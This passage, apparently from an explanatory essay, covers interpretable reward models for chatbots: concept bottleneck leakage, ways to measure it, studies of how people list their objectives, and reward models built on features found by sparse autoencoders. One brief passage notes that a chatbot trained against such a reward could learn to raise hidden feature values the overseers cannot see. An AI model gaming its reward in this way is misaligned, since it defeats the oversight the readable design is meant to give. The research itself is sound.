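The design's main attraction is that people can correct it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can replace the predicted value with the right one, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, independent training gave the best results, as one would expect, because it trains f on true values.

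Two of Koh and colleagues' results are less encouraging for transparent reward models. With λ at only 0.01, correcting the concepts made the X-ray grades slightly worse, so f must have relied on something in the predicted values other than the concepts. Corrections also helped less when f was a weighted sum, as it is in most transparent reward models, than when it was a small neural network. They could not explain this difference.

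### How decimals can carry a missing value

A reply is either polite or not, but g typically outputs a number such as 0.73. Ideally, this number would express only the network's confidence that the reply is polite. But joint training also favours encoding other information in the decimals if that improves the final decision.

Suppose raters approve a reply if at least two of three things are true: it is accurate, it is polite, and it leaves the decision to the user. All eight combinations are equally common. The model has concepts for accuracy and politeness only. Raters always approve if both are present and never approve if both are absent. In the remaining half of cases, approval depends on whether the reply leaves the decision to the user, so the model's predictions can be right only 50% of the time. Overall, a model with these two concepts can predict the raters' decisions correctly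 at most 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75% of the time.

Now suppose g outputs 0.9 or 0.6 for accurate replies and 0.4 or 0.1 for inaccurate ones, using the higher number of each pair when the reply leaves the decision to the user. For politeness, it outputs 1 or 0. The model approves a reply if

"accurate" + 0.5 × "polite" > 0.75

| Accurate | Polite | Leaves decision to user | Predicted "accurate" | Score | Raters approve |
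|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.6 | No |
| No | No | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| No | No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

The model is right every time, 25 points above the limit. It would also pass a test of its concepts, since rounding the predicted "accurate" to 0 or 1 always gives the right answer. But anyone who reads the formula will conclude that raters care only about accuracy and politeness, and twice as much about accuracy.

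Correcting a concept's value can now introduce an error. The fourth reply is accurate, but it is rude and makes the decision for the user. If someone corrects its accuracy value from 0.6 to the true value of 1, its score rises to 1.0 and the model approves a reply that raters reject.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with the same structure. Their model had to predict whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only the first two. A network that received the true concepts was right 75% of the time. Jointly trained bottleneck models were right more than 90% of the time when λ was 0.1 or less. The learned decision rule also overstated the importance of one concept.

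They then added an extra, unlabelled unit, hoping it would encode the missing concept and stop the labelled units from leaking information about it. The extra unit did not reliably encode the concept, and the labelled units still leaked.

### Evidence from X-rays and digits

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the X-ray task by training models with one concept at a time. Models given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models that had to predict the concept themselves had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. A number that recorded only bone spurs, for example, would be unlikely to do so well. Independently trained models had errors close to those of models given the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues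 suggested that independent training might be the only method that works as intended.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed that sequential training can also leak information, even though g learns the concepts before it is used for a decision. They trained a network on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer to both was always no, so it could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given only the two predicted probabilities, told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

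This happens because the probability reflects how closely an image resembles a 4. A 9 may get a higher probability than a 0, for instance, and f can learn to use the difference. This can happen even if training doesn't reward the concept network for encoding extra information.

### Whether yes-or-no concepts stop leakage

One possible remedy for leakage is to round every prediction, so that the model passes only yes or no to f (a "hard" model) instead of the decimals (a "soft" model). Published accounts disagree about whether rounding works. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes leakage as occurring with soft values, but Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that it may be a problem whatever form the concepts take.

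Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the soft values ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the hard values c already give:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the example above, someone who knows the two true concepts is certain about half the replies and has one bit of uncertainty about the other half, which averages 0.5 bits. The decimals remove all of this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. If the predictions were rounded, f would receive only c, and the leakage would be zero.

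Mahinpei and colleagues based their doubts about hard concepts on a different effect. They drew random boundaries through a set of digit images and used "which side is this image on?" as a concept with no meaning. The task was again to tell odd from even:

| Meaningless concepts | Accuracy with yes or no | Accuracy with decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

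The decimals leak information, as the last column shows. The yes-or-no answers are also informative, but they hide nothing, because each correctly records which side of a boundary the image is on. Many such answers together describe an image in some detail, and f can use them as proxies for other properties that help it predict. Rounding can't prevent this, just as rounding the length of a reply couldn't stop a reward model from using length as a proxy for accuracy.

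In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) found that variants with yes-or-no concepts retained about as much unlisted information as ordinary models in the layer before rounding. On MPI3D, an image dataset where the concepts give little information about the answer, that layer removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about an unlisted factor in an ordinary concept model and 28.2% in a variant that rounds afterwards. The ordinary model's decisions were right 99.9% of the time and the variant's 24.2%. The information was still inside the variant's network, but rounding had kept it from reaching the decision.

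Rounding concepts to yes or no therefore stops information from reaching the decision through the decimals of the concept scores. But a concept may still not mean what its name suggests, and a predictor's mistakes can still follow a pattern. If the "polite" predictor mostly errs in favour of replies that leave decisions to the user, that preference still partly affects the model's decision after rounding.

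How much accuracy a model loses by rounding its concepts to yes or no depends on what the concepts leave out. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), the concepts for birds described each species almost completely, and hard models, which round, identified 67.3% of birds, compared with 67.5% for soft models, which don't. Park's model also uses yes-or-no concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together, and it reached 72.4%. On MPI3D, where the concepts were poor predictors, the variant that rounds lost about 76 points.

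### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed scores that compare each predicted concept with the true one. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y), or 0 if this is negative

In the example about replies, the true value of "accurate" removes 19% of the uncertainty about raters' approval and the predicted value removes 50%, so the score for "accurate" is 0.31. The score for "polite" is 0.

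A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures whether predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true concepts do. It would be 0 in the example, because the decimals carry information about a value that isn't on the list. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also uses information theory to measure leakage.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted essentially every concept and every answer correctly. When the true concepts replaced all the predicted ones, the λ = 0.1 model remained accurate, but the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy fell 67 points short of what the true concepts allow. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For hard models, both scores were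 close to zero.

The researchers also found that removing concepts the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Raising λ generally reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values could increase it again.

Leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when a weighted sum was used for a task it can't express. This is a particular concern for readable reward formulas. A linear formula can't express the rule that jokes are welcome except to someone grieving, but a network that predicts a "humour" score could give low scores to jokes told to grieving users. The formula would look simple because the exception was contained in the humour score.

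### Dropping a value or mislabelling it

Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models never had a real bottleneck. Training requires each predicted value to contain enough information to identify its concept, but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information too. In principle, a single unit could encode the whole image and still meet this requirement.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty that pulls each value towards a fixed number, 3 for yes and −3 for no, so that the decimals can encode little else. On MPI3D, the strongest penalty reduced the unlisted information from 28.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the same penalty reduced the unlisted information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

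Designers with an incomplete list of concepts must therefore choose between a strict bottleneck, which makes worse decisions because it discards whatever the concepts omit, and a leaky one, which keeps some of that information under labels that no longer describe it accurately. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't record. A leaky model might encode signs of spread in the tumour grade. A doctor who corrected that grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

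### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. Lists generated by language models tend to be incomplete too. With an incomplete list, a model that allows no leakage will be inaccurate, and user studies suggest that people are reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability.

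Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the model retains the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and keeps the information about each concept in a known place, so that correcting a concept doesn't destroy the other information. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong decisions made when every concept has its true value. The concept units are fixed in that case, so the missing information has to go elsewhere.

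Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 extra unlabeled units. These units are a side channel, meaning that information can reach the decision through them without passing through the named concepts. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model was more accurate on average as the researcher corrected more of them.

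The two models also appeared to use the concepts in much the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about the same as for two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the added penalty, only 2.0 matched. A leaky model of this kind offers a partial explanation and good accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to prefer a strict model whose explanation is no better and whose accuracy is far worse.

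This argument is strong when applied to a tool that identifies birds, and it disproves the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. It is weaker when people want to use the concepts to check what a model rewards.

Espinosa Zarlenga says that even a strict model can't fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. Such a model may get the bird wrong, but the 22 concepts still explain the answer it gives, because anyone can recompute that answer from them. The leaky model's decision also depends on 500 unnamed numbers. The matching lists of top weights don't measure how much those numbers contribute together, but the 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that they contribute a great deal.

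Parisini and colleagues found that poor results after concepts are corrected reliably indicate leakage, but good results don't rule it out. Some models that represent each concept with a long list of numbers leaked heavily and still performed well after correction, partly because their training included corrected concepts.

Reward models face a further problem that bird classifiers don't, because a training algorithm searches for replies that score highly. If an unnamed number can raise the reward, the chatbot may learn to raise that number, and a person reading the concept scores won't see why the replies are changing. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that learning from misleading correlations is a legitimate concern, but treats it as a general weakness of neural networks.

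A strict model's poor accuracy also shows an overseer that the concept list is missing something. Mahinpei and colleagues similarly suggest that designers look for new concepts or refine the old ones if decimals predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values do. A team could train a leaky model to find out how much is missing and use a strict one as the reward.

If the strict model is too inaccurate to use, a separate side channel is still better than leakage inside the named concepts, because the designer can display how many points the channel added to each reply's score. However, Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may also carry information about the named concepts, so correcting one of them might not remove all of its influence.

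### A concept bottleneck reward model

The reward model of Laguna and colleagues applies this design to chatbots. Its ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For each reply, the network predicts an average score on every concept and a measure of its uncertainty. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that depend on the prompt.

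The experiments mainly tested a way to train the model with fewer concept labels. Laguna and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four replies to each. GPT-4o labelled every pair of replies on all ten concepts, but the researchers gave the model only some of these labels during training, choosing those they expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Over five runs, concept accuracy rose faster with this method than with labels chosen at random, while accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same.

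These results can't show what the model would do with an omitted value. Laguna and colleagues calculated the preferred reply from a weighted sum of GPT-4o's scores on the same ten concepts instead of using people's preferences, so no other value could affect the outcome. They also tracked only concept accuracy and preference accuracy. Such measures can miss leakage, since the two shape models of Parisini and colleagues scored equally well on them despite leaking very different amounts.

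With real preferences, several characteristics of the model would encourage leakage. It trains concepts and preferences jointly, its concept scores are continuous, its formula is linear, and its ten concepts are unlikely to cover everything people want. The prompt-dependent weights could amplify the leakage. The network that sets them doesn't take the reply as input, so it can't detect whether a reply leaves a decision to the user. But if the honesty score partly reflected whether the reply did so, the network could give honesty more weight whenever someone asked for advice about an ageing parent.

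Laguna and colleagues warn mostly about a different kind of leakage, in which the language model has already seen the preference data. Llama 3 8B had probably seen UltraFeedback during its training. Its internal representation of the replies already correlated strongly with the concepts, and extra concept labels barely helped, so they used the older Llama 2 7B for their main results. They add that concept bottlenecks are themselves vulnerable to leakage, and that a contaminated language model would compound the problem and make the reward model's reasoning harder to follow.

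### Checking a reward model for leakage

The most direct check uses pairs of replies that differ only in the omitted value. A tester could take replies about the father's care that leave the decision to the daughter, write a second version of each that makes the decision for her, and keep the pairs that raters score equally on all ten concepts. A strict model should show no consistent preference between the versions. If those that leave the decision to her score 0.4 higher on average, that gap corresponds to about a 60% probability of being preferred, since σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. The model's concept scores would show which concepts produced the difference. Raters might have missed a real difference in a concept such as helpfulness, so the tester should ask them again about any concept whose score changed.

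Writing such pairs requires someone to think of the omitted value first, but Margeloiu and colleagues' comparison does not. For a reward model, the tester would collect human ratings on the ten concepts, fit the best possible rule from those ratings to people's choices, and test it on new pairs. If the rule predicts 70% of choices and the reward model predicts 78%, the extra 8 points probably come from something other than the concepts. The ratings should be averaged over several people, because a single rater's mistakes would lower the rule's accuracy and make a reward model appear to leak when it doesn't.

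A tester can also replace the predicted concept scores with human ratings on the same scale and see whether the reward model gets worse at predicting choices. A large drop in accuracy may indicate leakage, but a small drop does little to rule it out, for the reasons Parisini and colleagues give.

A more drastic test is to retrain the model with shuffled concept labels, which carry no information about people's choices. A strict model should then do little better than guessing. If a reward model still predicts people's choices well, it must be using something other than its named concepts. The test shows how much information the design lets through, but not which values that information carries.

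## How complete a list of attributes can be

The problems described so far all begin with a list that leaves something out, so the obvious remedy is a more complete list. A list can be complete in two senses. It is complete on reflection if it names everything that people, after careful thought, would say matters, and complete for prediction if no further feature would help predict the choices they actually make.

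A list can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose every reply in a dataset is honest. A list that omits honesty then predicts people's choices as well as one that includes it, although nearly everyone would say that honesty matters. Or suppose people tend to choose replies with bullet points but, on reflection, don't think bullet points matter. A list of everything these people endorse would predict their choices better if it also included the use of bullet points.

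### What people forget to list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people can list what matters to them when asked about decisions they know a lot about. Business students first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them, and marked which of those they had already written down.

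| | Degree, full-time students | Degree, executive students | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Named without help | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

All three groups missed more than half of their own objectives. The internship group was in the middle of making the decision, and had a week to think about it, a reminder and encouragement to consult other people.

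Participants often forgot objectives that mattered to them. Among the full-time students, 10% had not named the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Their figures were 35% and 79%. The internship group rated forgotten objectives at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had named.

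People may tick more objectives than they care about, because ticking a box is easy. To check for this, the researchers asked the internship group to rate an objective nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It got only 2.9, so people were not rating everything highly. The counts also depend on how finely the master list divides objectives, although participants could match one broad objective of their own to several on the list. None of the studies tested whether a fuller list leads to better decisions.

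Keeney found a similar result at a new software company, Seagate Software. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and invited them to correct his notes. Their combined answers gave 39 specific objectives, and the group agreed that these described what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%. Only one of the 12 had named being a good corporate citizen.

Bond and colleagues conclude that a model of people's choices will often suffer from omitted-variable bias if it uses only the factors those people report. This conclusion applies directly to reward models.

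### How to get a longer list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for the causes and tested remedies in later experiments, reported in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*. They sorted the objectives from the earlier studies into categories and found that people had named many from one category and few from the others. In one study, people named 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.6 in their worst. If categories had made no difference, the figures would have been 1.8 and 1.4.

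The largest experiment asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship. They named 6.4 on average and then received one of six prompts to try again:

| Prompt for the second attempt | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Most people miss over half; add any more you can | 2.77 |
| The same, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |
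| The same warning; add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same warning; add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same warning; add at least nine | 4.87 |

People who were only asked to check their lists added almost nothing. Those who learned that their lists were probably incomplete added several objectives, and people given a higher target added more. Overall, people rated the additions as highly as their original objectives.

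Showing students examples did not help in another experiment. Those who saw four sample objectives before they began later recognised 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. All four samples concerned reputation, ranking or academic quality, so a more varied set might have done less harm. Still, a designer who shows people a few typical criteria for a good reply and asks what is missing may narrow their answers.

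Bond and colleagues advise people to write a list alone, try to double its length, and only then consult other people or a ready-made list. Members of a group should do this separately before they talk, because discussion draws everyone towards the ideas already raised. The final list should include every member's objectives. For the chatbot that advises on an ageing father, this would mean collecting separate lists from people who have cared for a parent, older people and doctors. One of these lists might well include leaving the decision to the family.

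Someone has to decide how to measure each objective on the list. Decision analysts call the measure an attribute. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) says that people usually give this choice too little thought, and that an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational (usable in practice) and understandable. The number of words in a reply is unambiguous and easy to obtain, but it does not directly measure whether the reply wastes the reader's time. These criteria apply to single attributes, so every attribute on a list could meet them and the list could still omit an objective.

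### Fixed lists in reward models

Designers of reward models have more often judged their lists by how well the attributes predict preferences. Their choice is also limited by the available data, since models such as *HelpSteer2* and ArmoRM can use only attributes that somebody has already paid to have rated. Designers also reuse attributes from earlier lists. For example, the ten concepts of Laguna and colleagues include all five *HelpSteer2* attributes.

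By 2025, newer models had overtaken ArmoRM. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on RewardBench 2, an updated version of the benchmark on which ArmoRM had done well. ArmoRM scored 66.5, while Skywork-Llama-8B, an opaque reward model of the same size, scored 71.8. ArmoRM did better on mathematics and on following precise instructions, but scored 12 points lower on safety and 17 points lower on a category called "focus". The two models also had different training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from ArmoRM's list of attributes.

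Rubrics, which can have new criteria for every prompt, have partly replaced these fixed lists. Some researchers instead start from existing comparisons and look for features that explain them.

One way to do this is to write the list by hand and test it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 features on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs that Siththaranjan and colleagues also used. Two were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were things a reward model might learn to reward by accident. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each conversation had, and *SEAL* used a regression to estimate how each feature was related to the scores of a reward model trained on the dataset. With the other features held equal, a harmless conversation scored 2.09 points more than a harmful one, and an eloquent conversation 0.81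 more than one that was not.

Even on this dataset, the reward model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. Some of those choices may be errors, so no list of features should be expected to predict every recorded choice. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly both times.

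Oprea and Bâra gave ten language models four hand-made features as extra inputs, namely a reply's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how similar it was to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, the models' AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was below 0.74 without the features and up to 0.84 with them. The features come from text the models already received, so the models had apparently been making poor use of it. The combined model is not transparent, because its reward also depends on the language model's unnamed features.

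### Letting the data suggest the features

Researchers who write the list of attributes by hand can only test ideas they already had. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead extract the features from the comparisons themselves, in three steps.

The method first turns each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Subtracting one reply's embedding from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ, but nobody can read it. A sparse autoencoder makes it more readable. This is a small neural network that summarises its input using only a few active features and then reconstructs the input from that summary. Here it has 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. To reconstruct thousands of differences this way, the network has to learn the ones that keep recurring. A feature's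 value is positive if the first reply has more of it, negative if the second does and zero if it is inactive.

At this stage the features have no names. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs where its value is large and describes what separates the replies, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers measure the correlation between its answers and the feature's values. They discard any feature whose correlation is not statistically significant.

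Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

P(first reply preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the replies, and α is a constant. Including ℓ keeps β from reflecting a preference about length. Both z and ℓ are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so if β is −0.5, a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

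#### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions. For five of the datasets, they compared the 32 features with the full embeddings and with a black-box reward model, which is a fine-tuned language model that reads both the prompt and the reply. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the black-box model's improvement.

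| Dataset | 32 features (AUC) | Embeddings (AUC) | Black-box model (AUC) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on a public chatbot site) | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

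This average is impressive for a list that fits on one page, but results vary widely between datasets. On LMArena, the features do almost as well as the black-box model. On HH-RLHF, they are only slightly better than guessing, and most of the shortfall (0.142 of 0.202) arises in the embeddings, before the autoencoder is applied.

Some annotators for Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the features active for that pair, and that 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore capture some of the reasons people give, but the rate for inactive features shows that the language model accepted loose matches.

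A comparison with another method suggests that the list is incomplete even for prediction. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads pairs of replies and proposes principles that explain the choices between them. The researchers took the ten strongest features from each method on each of five datasets and put both sets into the same regression. Of the 50 features from each method, 34 of the researchers' own and 21 from Inverse Constitutional AI still predicted choices significantly. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broad principles, such as answering with specifics, but missed some narrower patterns with large effects.

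### Preferences that the data can't measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A dataset's measurable preferences are the ways its paired replies differ. Its expressed preferences are the differences that predict which reply people choose, so a preference must be measurable to be expressed.

Even when a linear reward model has a feature for something people value, the training data may not determine its weight. Suppose the model has a feature for whether a reply leaves the decision to the user, but in every training pair both replies do or neither does. The feature then cancels out of every comparison, as grief did in the example about jokes, and any weight on it fits the data equally well. Training methods usually favour small weights, so this one would probably end up near zero, and a reader of the formula would conclude that people don't care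 who makes the decision.

What a dataset can measure depends heavily on how its replies were produced. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's replies came from a single model, which wrote four at a time with instructions to make their values diverse. Those replies differ in substance, for instance in whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Neither set of comparisons could support all the features found in the other.

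The first two steps of the method don't use people's choices, so a team can run them before paying for any ratings. For example, if carers have said that a chatbot should leave decisions to the family, the team can check whether any of its pairs of replies differ in that respect and, if not, write some that do.

One feature discovered in Community Alignment is whether a reply presents the answer as depending on the person's preferences and circumstances or makes a definite recommendation. The replies differed on this feature in 12% of pairs, but it changed the chance of being chosen by only 1 percentage point, so a designer who cared only about prediction could drop it.

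An average near zero can have several explanations, though. Perhaps nobody cares whether an answer is definite, or some people want a definite answer and others resent one. The preference may also depend on the question, since people may be happy for a chatbot to choose their restaurant but not their father's care home. Individuals differed widely on another feature. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

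### What discovered features still leave out

Automatic discovery removes the need for someone to think of every feature, but each step has its own way of losing a value.

#### The length of the list

An autoencoder with 32 features will tend to represent differences that are large and common. It is less likely to represent something that matters a great deal in only one pair out of a thousand. Movva and colleagues also tried larger autoencoders. On Community Alignment, increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct, reliably described features from 24 to 72. But across the seven datasets, longer lists did not predict choices any better, so the researchers kept 32.

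That decision is sensible if the aim is prediction. But a value can matter to people without improving the AUC, so the 48 additional features are worth examining if the aim is to find everything people might endorse.

#### What the embeddings register

The autoencoder can't find a difference that the embeddings don't record. The researchers removed questions that have correct answers, partly because they thought text embeddings were unlikely to encode correctness. Two replies about a drug dose, one right and one wrong by a factor of ten, may have nearly the same embedding. The equal-features test therefore also applies here, with the embedding's 1,536 numbers as the features. A medical chatbot's reward designed with this method alone could lack a feature for accuracy even if it had one for emojis.

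The main version also ignores the prompt. The researchers found that this usually makes little difference, perhaps because a reply often reveals what the user asked. On HH-RLHF, however, letting the prompt interact with the reply raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Some preferences depend on this interaction, such as welcoming jokes except when someone is grieving.

#### The names

On average, 19.6 of the 32 features received a description that passed the significance test. Descriptions could pass and still be inaccurate: their average correlation with the features' values was only 0.33, so a person who scored replies using the descriptions alone would often get different values. The AUC figures were calculated from the features' numerical values, and a reward based on people's judgements of the described properties might predict less well.

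A feature can be accurately named and still mislead. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Annotators were apparently objecting to the irrelevance rather than to environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The effect of irrelevance was therefore attributed to the sustainability feature, as in the omitted-variable formula. A reward model trained on this data might then penalise a reply about sustainability even when the user had asked for it.

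#### Preferences that nobody should reward

On LMArena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In most pairs with high values for this feature, one reply correctly refused a harmful request and the other often complied. People overwhelmingly voted for the less safe reply. In HH-RLHF, annotators favoured direct advice over clarifying questions by 7 points, so a reply that first asked the woman what she and her father wanted would probably lose votes there.

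A list meant to predict choices has to include such features, and a reward model fitted to those choices will weight them as voters did. But when a feature is readable, someone can notice it and object. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and performance on the other categories did not get worse.

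The method found the pattern, but the researchers had to decide that it was a problem, because the votes don't distinguish a dislike of justified refusals from a dislike of unhelpful answers. To make that judgement, they needed some idea of what people ought to want from a chatbot, and Bond and colleagues were trying to help people write lists of exactly that kind.

### Reward models built on discovered features

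Movva and colleagues use their features mainly to study datasets. Two other groups have built reward models from features found by sparse autoencoders, and these models differ a good deal in how much of each one a person can read.

Zhang and colleagues keep the linear form in their model, SARM. Its reward is a weighted sum of the features active for a given reply, with weights learned from ordinary comparisons. The features come from an autoencoder trained on the internal activity of a Llama 3 language model as it processed ordinary web text. The 8-billion-parameter version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any reply. GPT-4o names features based on passages that activate them.

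The best version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than Skywork-Llama-8B and well above ArmoRM, so a linear reward over discovered features can be as accurate as an unreadable one. People can also adjust it. Changing the weight of one safety-related feature raised scores for safe replies to dangerous prompts and hardly changed scores for other replies.

The model is harder to read because nobody can check all 65,000 names, and some of those in the paper are doubtful. A feature called "ethical considerations" activates on a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also on a routine offer to answer further questions. A user might therefore think a reply earned points for ethics when it earned them for ending politely.

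Training could also cause leakage. It leaves the autoencoder unchanged but keeps adjusting the language model layers that feed it, so the features can pick up extra information, as in a jointly trained concept bottleneck. GPT-4o names the features once this training is finished, so the names should reflect large changes in meaning but may miss small ones.

The researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with random numbers and trained the rest as before. The score fell by 5.2 points to 68.4, which suggests that the autoencoder's features help. But the model with meaningless features still beat ArmoRM, which has 19 named objectives, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a model's features match their names.

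*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a much shorter list. It takes an existing autoencoder and counts how often each feature is active in preferred and in rejected replies. It then keeps the 128 features that most favour preferred replies and the 128 that most favour rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal activity, and the reward model measures how far a reply lies along each of the 256 directions.

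A small neural network then turns these measurements into a score, so SparseRM has a list of features but no formula that a person could work through. Its main attraction is cost, since training adjusts fewer than 1% as many parameters as a conventional reward model. The researchers compared several possible inputs on three datasets:

| Input to the final network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
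|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the autoencoder's features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| All the internal activity | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions predict almost as well as the full internal activity, but random directions come within 3 points of it, so this result is weak evidence that the list of attributes is nearly complete. Each direction mixes many properties of a reply, and a few hundred such mixtures contain most of the information the network needs, regardless of their labels. The autoencoder's own feature activity, which is mostly zeros and the easiest of these inputs to interpret, gave less accurate predictions than the selected directions on all three datasets.

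## Germany's twelve-criterion credit score

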